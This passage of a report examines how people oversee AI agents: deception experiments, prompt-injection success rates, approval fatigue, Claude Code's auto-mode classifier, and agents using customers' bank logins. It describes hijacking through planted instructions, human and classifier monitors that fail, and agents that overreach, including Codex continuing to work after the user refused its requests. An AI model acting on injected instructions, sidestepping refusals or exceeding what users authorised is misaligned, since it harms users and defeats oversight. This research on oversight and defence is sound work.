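| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI to do tasks accurately | 3.65 | 4.30 |
| How often they double-check it | 4.31 | 3.82 |
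| Confidence in spotting problems | 3.96 | 4.11 |

The first group trusted AI less than the second and said they checked it more, but felt almost as able to spot problems. The difference in confidence is probably real (p = 0.024), but it is less than a quarter of the difference in trust.

The researchers describe this as the effect of negative experience. But they asked people whether they had "heard of or experienced" problems, so someone who had only read about a deleted inbox could have answered yes. The comparison also can't show whether the experience or the suspicion came first, since suspicious people may look harder for mistakes and remember them better.

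People who know AI fails are still very sure they will catch its failures because they learn about an agent's mistakes mostly by catching them. Someone who has caught five errors and missed twenty remembers only the five.

People who had encountered problems before, or weren't sure whether they had, detected more of the compromised tasks, but still missed more than nine in ten. They noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for people who hadn't encountered problems.

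Dissanayake and colleagues offer better evidence that experience can change behaviour, because they measured the same people twice. After three programming tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the faults they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Asking people what they have checked may therefore reveal more than asking how sure they are.

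The researchers recommend training people with simulated attacks. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But they were only stating an intention, minutes after learning that they had been in a security experiment.

### Are technical professionals easier to fool?

Technical professionals with the basic warning noticed something wrong in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. The researchers call this an expert's paradox and suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but forget to question how the agent produced it.

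The difference is not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for professionals and 33 of 342 for everyone else. If the two groups were equally good at noticing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. Professionals also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but combining all three groups only lowers that figure to about 17%. Both calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat each person's three tasks as independent.

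The groups didn't do the same mix of tasks either. The researchers directed people with software or medical backgrounds to tasks that needed such knowledge, and few people noticed the attacks in those tasks, whatever their background. Among people who did the same task, the software recommendation, no professionals noticed anything and 8.1% of other users did, which may be a difference of only three people.

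The results for formal education support the idea somewhat better. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. But a doctorate isn't the same as technical expertise, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed far more silent faults than beginners did.

These results may be compatible. Knowing how to program helps people spot faulty code, but it helps less when the code is fine and the problem is the source of the agent's advice. The experiment gives good evidence that technical professionals also miss these attacks, but not that they miss more of them than other people do.

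### Nothing to lose

Participants earned about €9 an hour, and all of them rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic. But they had no money, job or private data at stake, and nobody would actually hire the wrong candidate or lose their own email.

Researchers have long known about this difficulty from studies of fake websites. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, found that people playing a role behaved less securely than people using their own passwords. Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argued that the study's whole method overstated how often people ignore security signs in real life. By the same reasoning, some of the 303 participants would have read more carefully if the inbox had been their own.

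Other features of the experiment push the result the opposite way. Participants answered questions about trust and checking just before they began, and after every task they were asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Nobody asks that at home, where a person who would have said "unsure" on a questionnaire might simply send the letter.

So the rate at which people notice attacks in daily life could be higher or lower than 8.6%. The experiment does show that educated, frequent users can accept a compromised agent's work when they have the documents in front of them. A better estimate would need a test with real stakes. For phishing, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) paired a role-playing study of several kinds of email, with 425 people, with a real-world test of one kind, with 488. A similar test of agents would be harder to run ethically, because the agent could do real damage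 before the participant could notice anything.

### The attacks are getting harder

Some attacks may give the user nothing to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

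Those attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to target. Real attackers usually lack that information, so the rates don't predict the results of everyday attacks.

Agents have also become much harder to hijack since GPT-4o. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in July 2026 and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

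| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, no extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| The same Claude models, with an automatic check on each action | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83% |

These were the newest Claude models at the time, and both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic paid for the test and also came out best in it. However, the testers withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should not have made them easier for Claude to resist. They didn't test the safeguards built into either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with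 a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and ten runs of one scenario are not independent.

OpenAI's models have improved too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in the company's own tests, one attack technique worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who learned about hijacking from the GPT-4o experiment could now be too pessimistic about some agents. That is also perception lag, since people can miss improvements in safety as easily as in skill.

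### Choosing a product without seeing the rates

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of product matters compared with the user's alertness. It takes how often participants in the deception experiment noticed the attacks and applies those rates to the Trajectory Labs results, although the two tests used different tasks and attacks.

| For every 10,000 attacks | Succeed | Succeed unnoticed, opening notice | Succeed unnoticed, interrupting alert |
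| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest Claude models, no extra safeguards | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 583 | 533 | 437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 1,903 | 1,739 | 1,427 |

Replacing the opening notice with the alert prevents about 18% of the unnoticed successes in each row, while moving from the bottom row to the top prevents more than 99%. Users would gain far more from knowing which agent resists attacks than from trying to watch an agent more closely.

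Users can't learn from experience which agents are more vulnerable. Suppose someone using GPT-5.6 Sol with full access faces ten attacks and has an 8.6% chance of noticing each one that succeeds. The chance that they notice any is about 15%. With one of the Claude models, it is below 0.1%. Most people would see nothing wrong with either product and could reasonably conclude that both were safe.

Published figures don't resolve the question either, because they depend so much on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the public competition, where beginners' attempts also counted. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports no successes in 200 attempts in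 a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A buyer would need to know which of these situations resembles their own use. The companies don't make that easy. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish results that can't be compared directly. Meta, for example, reports that its protective filters cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but it measured this on a public benchmark, not in a finished product.

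Willison (2026) advised against using an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even after one assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts to hack it, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. A person can follow that advice without knowing which product is safer, for example by letting an agent draft payments but not send them.

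## Why users approve almost every permission request

A person who lets an agent draft payments but not send them makes one decision in advance. Coding agents have usually asked users to make many small decisions as they work. When the model requests a tool that could change something, the program running the model pauses and shows an approval prompt, asking the user to permit that action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could by default read and search files freely but asked before changing a file or running a command. The user could approve the action, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again" for similar commands.

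In principle, an approval prompt protects against mistakes, hijacking and misaligned models, because the user can refuse a harmful command without knowing why the agent proposed it. It also lets the user stop the command before it does damage, which a record of the agent's actions can't do. But it protects only users who read the request, understand it and are willing to refuse.

Most permission prompts show the raw command, which technical users can judge but others typically can't, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a programmer may learn little from the command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. That paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists problems with user review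 as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do, and some reports involved both problems.

### Lessons from Android

Phone users faced a similar problem long before agents. In 2012, an Android phone listed everything an app wanted to access just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and interviewed another 25, whom they also watched installing apps. In both groups, about 17% looked at the list during an installation. Among the people they watched, 42% didn't know the list existed.

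Those who did read the list often misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. One permission let an app make phone calls but appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew what it did.

Three of the people interviewed said they used to read the list of permissions but had stopped, and another no longer worried about location tracking because so many apps asked for it. Android's designers had shown permissions at installation because people who see too many requests start clicking "OK" on all of them, but most users dismissed the installation screen anyway. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk and describing the rest by what could go wrong.

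A fifth of interviewees noticed permissions and understood them fairly well, which gave the researchers some hope because those people could warn others in app reviews. That safeguard is much weaker for a coding agent. An app asks all its users for the same permissions, but an agent writes each command for one person's project, so nobody else has had a chance to review it.

In 2015, Google changed Android so that apps ask for the riskier permissions while they are running. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on browser warnings, which found that a warning's design affects how people respond, but that repeated exposure can reduce their attention. Coding agents later began asking for permission far more often than phones had.

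### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97. Anthropic therefore compares approval rates for commands and plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

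But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, whereas few people have a preferred way to list the files in a folder. Rejections therefore show that users think about plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one. Most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted the flawed plans they saw.

Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude Code run some commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

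Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid approving one harmless script may still be letting the agent run any Python program months later.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and approving the command did no damage. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

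Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a setting in which another AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic published:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
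| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better as a second check if the classifier handled routine requests and sent them only a few doubtful ones.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early.

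The setting may have contributed to that. Like the participants in the deception experiment, the testers had nothing to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects.

It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands, since anyone who refused everything would have scored perfectly. The classifier's high score doesn't seem to come from blocking everything, because in an earlier test it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

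### Fewer requests in plainer words

These testers were coding, so their results may not apply to people who use agents for email and shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far.

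That is more than four times the rate at which the professional testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third requested actions that went too far, so participants had more reason to stay alert.

The seven actions also varied in how objectionable they were. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that did no obvious harm. Only 12 let it read private messages. People may judge requests better when they are few and clear, but these two studies are too different to establish this.

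Yan also tested whether people do better if they decide in advance. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, participants approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked only 39.6% of such actions.

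Yan recruited some of this group separately, so differences between these participants and the others may have affected the result. If the rules themselves made people more permissive, it may be because setting them made people feel protected, as warnings did for some participants in the deception experiment.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Neither experiment shows how much harm prompts prevent in real work. Anthropic looked for evidence in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

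Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

This doesn't establish that auto mode makes serious harm less than half as likely, because the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flags 1% of those with manual approval. The result then depends on how many auto mode sessions it flags, as these invented numbers show:

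| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged as often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

Auto mode comes out worse if the system flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

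People also chose which mode to use. A developer may be more likely to keep manual approval for work on a live database, where mistakes do the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison shows that serious harm sometimes got past manual approval in real work, but not how much of that harm auto mode would have prevented.

### More freedom, more interruptions

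Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published while manual approval was still the default, examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a period of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

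Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a practice known as supervising by exception. Salerno and colleagues found similar habits in a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents mid-task.

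In the same survey, 33.6% of respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. In interviews, one practitioner complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, which may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

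Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly watching the quality of the work. The most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented something dangerous, but a user checking for bad code may not be checking for leaked passwords.

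The increase in interruptions is also modest, since experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the result as more freedom without much more intervention. Some of the increase may come from users turning off permission prompts, because they can then no longer correct the agent by refusing a request. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input.

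Users with 750 sessions were also unusual. The analysis covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 by the time of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Their habits may not show how a typical user changes. Even within this group, both explanations could be true, because the same person can become better at noticing when work is going badly and worse at reading permission requests.

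### When it makes sense to click through

Approving requests without reading them can be a sensible use of time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it would cost them more than it saves. By this test, a precaution is worthwhile only if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

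Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours dealing with it. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley's examples included browser warnings about a website's security certificate. Nearly all of these warnings were false alarms, and he found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Most approval prompts also concern harmless actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). All the actions in this sample came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, not from Claude Code, and a model classified them from limited context. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses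 them.

Herley's test can be applied to a single approval prompt. People in Yan's experiment who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or roughly 8 seconds each. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a careful reader catches half of the dangerous ones, and the damage takes ten hours (36,000 seconds) to repair. Checking one request then saves, on average:

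1/10,000 × 1/2 × 36,000 = 1.8 seconds

That is less than the 8 seconds the check takes. The result changes with the size of the damage, the reader's attention and which requests they check:

| Requests checked | Dangerous requests | Share caught | Time to repair damage | Average saving per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 10 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 100 hours | 18 seconds |
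| All | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 100 hours | 4.9 seconds |
| Only irreversible actions | 1 in 80 | 50% | 10 hours | 225 seconds |

The last row assumes that 0.8% of requests are irreversible and that these include all the dangerous ones. Checking every request is worthwhile only if the damage could be very large, and even then not for someone as inattentive as the professional testers. Checking only the irreversible actions saves far more time than it takes. Herley's argument therefore supports approving routine requests quickly, but not approving a deletion without reading it.

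In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The testers' low rate of refusing dangerous commands is a reason to doubt that people do this reliably. Doing so is also hard when every request looks like another line of code, because users have to read each one to find out whether it deserves attention.

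Sending people fewer requests would help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and compares a system that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second involves more human oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve a dangerous action out of fatigue. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Felt and colleagues made a similar recommendation for phones in 2012.

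The calculation has two weaknesses as a defence of clicking through. The result depends heavily on how often requests are dangerous, and little public evidence exists on that. If the rate were one in 1,000, the saving in the first row would be 18 seconds, and checking every request would be worthwhile. The calculation also counts only the user's own losses. Herley noted that banks usually repaid victims of online fraud, which gave customers less reason to take precautions. Similarly, a developer who approves a command that leaks customer records may bear only a small part of the damage, so a choice that saves the developer time can still be bad for everyone affected.

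### Who writes the threat model now

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this default to every plan. Users who had already set a different default kept it.

Auto mode allows some actions without a special check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A classifier reviews riskier actions, such as most commands. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. A separate filter checks the material the agent reads for planted instructions.

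When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Looking for another way lets the work continue, but it can also undermine a refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, another company's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

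Under manual approval, users decided whether each action was dangerous, but in auto mode a classifier makes most of those decisions using Anthropic's written rules. Anthropic's threat model covers honest mistakes, prompt injection, misaligned models and agents that do more than the user wanted. More than 20 default rules block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the user's company or turning off security logs. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working on. Users can add trusted places and change the rules, but auto mode suspends their broadest permissions, such as permission to run any Python program.

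These defaults matter because people disagree about what is too risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged whether an agent could safely take each of 125 actions without asking. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No set of rules could satisfy all of them, so the company that writes the defaults decides many borderline cases for people who never read the rules.

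Users still influence these decisions, perhaps without realising it, because the classifier treats their messages as evidence of what they permit. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the classifier allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

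A vague request can therefore have the effect of an approval. People accustomed to manual prompts may not expect this, because the agent used to ask them before doing anything serious. Yan cites an independent test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on how they handled permission prompts before. Anthropic describes it as a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Most of the evidence for the new default comes from Anthropic, which benefits when people let Claude do more work, although auto mode also did better in tests that Anthropic commissioned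 from Trajectory Labs.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too, including for people who don't write code. These people will see fewer of the permission requests that programmers learned to click through. But users learn that an agent can delete a file or send a message even from requests they approve without much thought, so people who start with auto mode will have fewer chances to learn what their agent can do.

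## Personal agents inside bank accounts in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, agents reached many people who had never used a coding tool. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, on its more expensive plans in September and extended them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on December 2. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects.

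Ten million people is about 3% of the two countries' population, and people can set up Muse without giving it a bank login. But many chores people would like to hand over, such as paying bills, involve money. Some customers gave their agents their bank passwords, and by mid-October the largest American banks had begun to block those agents.

### When an errand changes midway

When a person asks an agent to buy something, the price may rise at checkout or the seller may want a deposit. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* that whether the agent then stops to ask depends heavily on the software around the model. They work for Wajo AI, which makes a personal assistant called Fo. They tested Fo and several alternatives in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and airlines, where a program played the user and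 answered the assistant's questions.

The tests contained traps. In one, the user said "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without approving it, so the assistant should have asked before sending anything. Other traps could lead it to repeat a private detail to a group. Each trap had a matching task in which the user did approve, so an assistant couldn't do well by refusing everything. Automatic graders flagged violations, and the researchers then read each one and counted those that did clear harm.

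| Assistant | Trap runs with a violation | Clear harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 72 of 175 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 48 of 169 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 43 of 174 | 15 |
| OpenClaw | 46 of 174 | Not given |
| Fo without its guardrails | 20 of 173 | 5 |
| Fo | 10 of 172 | 0 |

With the guardrails, Fo still wrote many of the same unrequested emails, but a separate check held them back and asked the user. In shopping errands, a model with only basic instructions would pay when shipping pushed the total over budget, then report the overspending. But the simulated user had to answer more questions from Fo, 0.82 per trust task compared with 0.23 to 0.50 from the models with basic instructions, and Fo was slightly less likely to go ahead when it should have.

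Wajo designed the test, and its own product came first. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary errands, which contain fewer traps. The paper has no results for Muse or Dots. According to the paper, the commercial assistants closest to Fo run only inside their makers' own services, so outsiders can't test them on the same tasks.

### What Axios reported

On October 22, the news site Axios reported that major American banks were finding "unauthorized" agents inside customers' accounts (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). In most of these cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a login, but the agent was unauthorized because most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts.

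Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or appear to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. Mills attributes nearly all of this to unnamed people, and the article doesn't give the number of accounts involved or describe a customer who lost money. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), a financial technology newsletter published four days later, noted that nobody had verified the most alarming claims.

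Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, although a spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Customers' agents may still have been using the platforms, because an agent that a customer has let in isn't necessarily rogue. The statement is also weak evidence that no rogue agents got in if Morgan Stanley has the same difficulty as another bank, where an executive told Axios that they struggle to tell whether a user has authorized an agent or it has gone rogue.

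The evidence of agents acting independently has a similar weakness, because a bank can see what an agent does in an account but not what its user asked for. Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals, not every click (quoted in Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid). If a customer tells an agent to get a fee refunded, it may phone the call centre, which the bank didn't expect and the customer never mentioned. The call might be what the customer wanted, or an unwelcome surprise like OpenClaw's email to the professor.

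The headlines were more dramatic than the reporting. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes Mills as saying that in many cases customers had simply handed over a username or password. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, wrote that Morgan Stanley had banned all third-party access, although Axios had reported only a block on agents. Someone who read the headlines would probably picture an intruder, and customers who had seen no sign of one would have no reason to reconsider giving their own assistant a password.

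### Two threat models of one login

The reports quote executives, professors and analysts but hardly any customers. The closest to a customer's view is a TechRadar column, *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, whose writer had worried about agents in bank accounts but hoped the banks would not ban them entirely. Customers' expectations therefore have to be inferred from their behaviour and from earlier studies of people who use agents.

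| | A customer who shares a password | A bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What could go wrong | The agent pays the wrong bill or the wrong amount | Any transfer the customer could make |
| Who could cause it | A clumsy agent | A clumsy agent, a hijacked one, or a thief with the same password |
| Warning sign | An odd message from the agent | Often none, because the login is valid |
| Precaution | Tell the agent what not to do | Block it, or let it only read |
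| Who pays | The bank, as after card fraud | The customer who shared the password |

The customer's column is a reconstruction, and some customers surely understand more than it shows. It fits Peng and Li's interviews, in which people underestimated how much an agent could do after receiving a task. The bank's column is close to the security engineer's model of an inbox assistant, except in the last row. If a planted instruction makes an agent that has the customer's password pay a stranger's invoice, the bank sees only a valid login and an ordinary payment.

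Perhaps few people are in this position yet. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that he gets a daily count of blocked agents and that "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He thinks people aren't using agents that way for their finances. His count leaves out any agents that Schwab mistook for customers. Colliander reports that Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Wired that most people don't even know what agents are.

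### What a password opens

Most banks already allow outside programs read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. An agent with this access can see financial information but can't act on it. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already work this way.

To set up a read-only connection, the customer typically logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share. The bank then issues the outside company a separate digital key, so the company never needs the password. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for example, the customer authorizes the bank to share information with an outside company and can later end the arrangement. The agent can use the key to check a balance, but the bank's computers will reject a transfer request, whether the agent made it by mistake or because of instructions in a stranger's email.

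An agent that has the customer's password can log in as the customer. The bank treats the session as the customer's own, so the agent can use whatever the customer can, which may include transfers, new payees and contact details. If the customer told the agent only to check the balance, the bank does not enforce that limit, just as nothing in Summer Yue's inbox enforced her instruction to "confirm before acting". Some banks ask for an extra code before a risky transfer, but an agent that also reads the customer's messages may find the code there.

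An agent that has the customer's password is also harder to remove than one that has a read-only key. The customer can cancel the key and carry on banking as before. If the agent has the password, they have to change it and make sure that any open session has ended.

Banks could also let customers give an agent limited access to an account, as they already do with people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets an account owner give another person a separate username and password. Some of these people can only view the account, while others can make specified transactions. A similar permission for an agent might let it pay the electricity company up to $200 a month and do nothing else.

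| | Shared password | Read-only key | Limited right to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts it can see | All the customer's | Those the customer chose | Those the customer chose |
| Money it can move | Whatever the customer could | None | Up to a set amount, to set recipients |
| What the bank sees | The customer | The outside company | The agent and its limits |
| How to end it | Change the password | Cancel the key | Cancel the permission |

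An agent that has read-only access to a bank account, and can also read strangers' emails and send messages, has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could make it leak the customer's balance and spending, but couldn't use the read-only key to empty the account.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorized electronic transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen bank card within two business days is generally liable for no more than $50. But Colliander, citing the trade publication Payments Dive, explains that a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

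So an agent can be unauthorized under the bank's rules while the payments it makes count as authorized. A person in the banking industry gave Dunya News the same explanation, saying the bank can't treat a transaction as unauthorized if the customer shared the login.

Suppose $2,000 leaves an account by mistake or fraud:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| A thief used a stolen card, and the customer reported it within two business days | The bank, apart from $50 |
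| An agent with the customer's password paid the wrong person | The customer, if the exception covers agents |
| The same agent paid after the customer had told the bank to stop accepting it | The exception no longer applies |
| A hacker took the password from the agent's maker | Unclear, because the customer never gave the hacker access |

No regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

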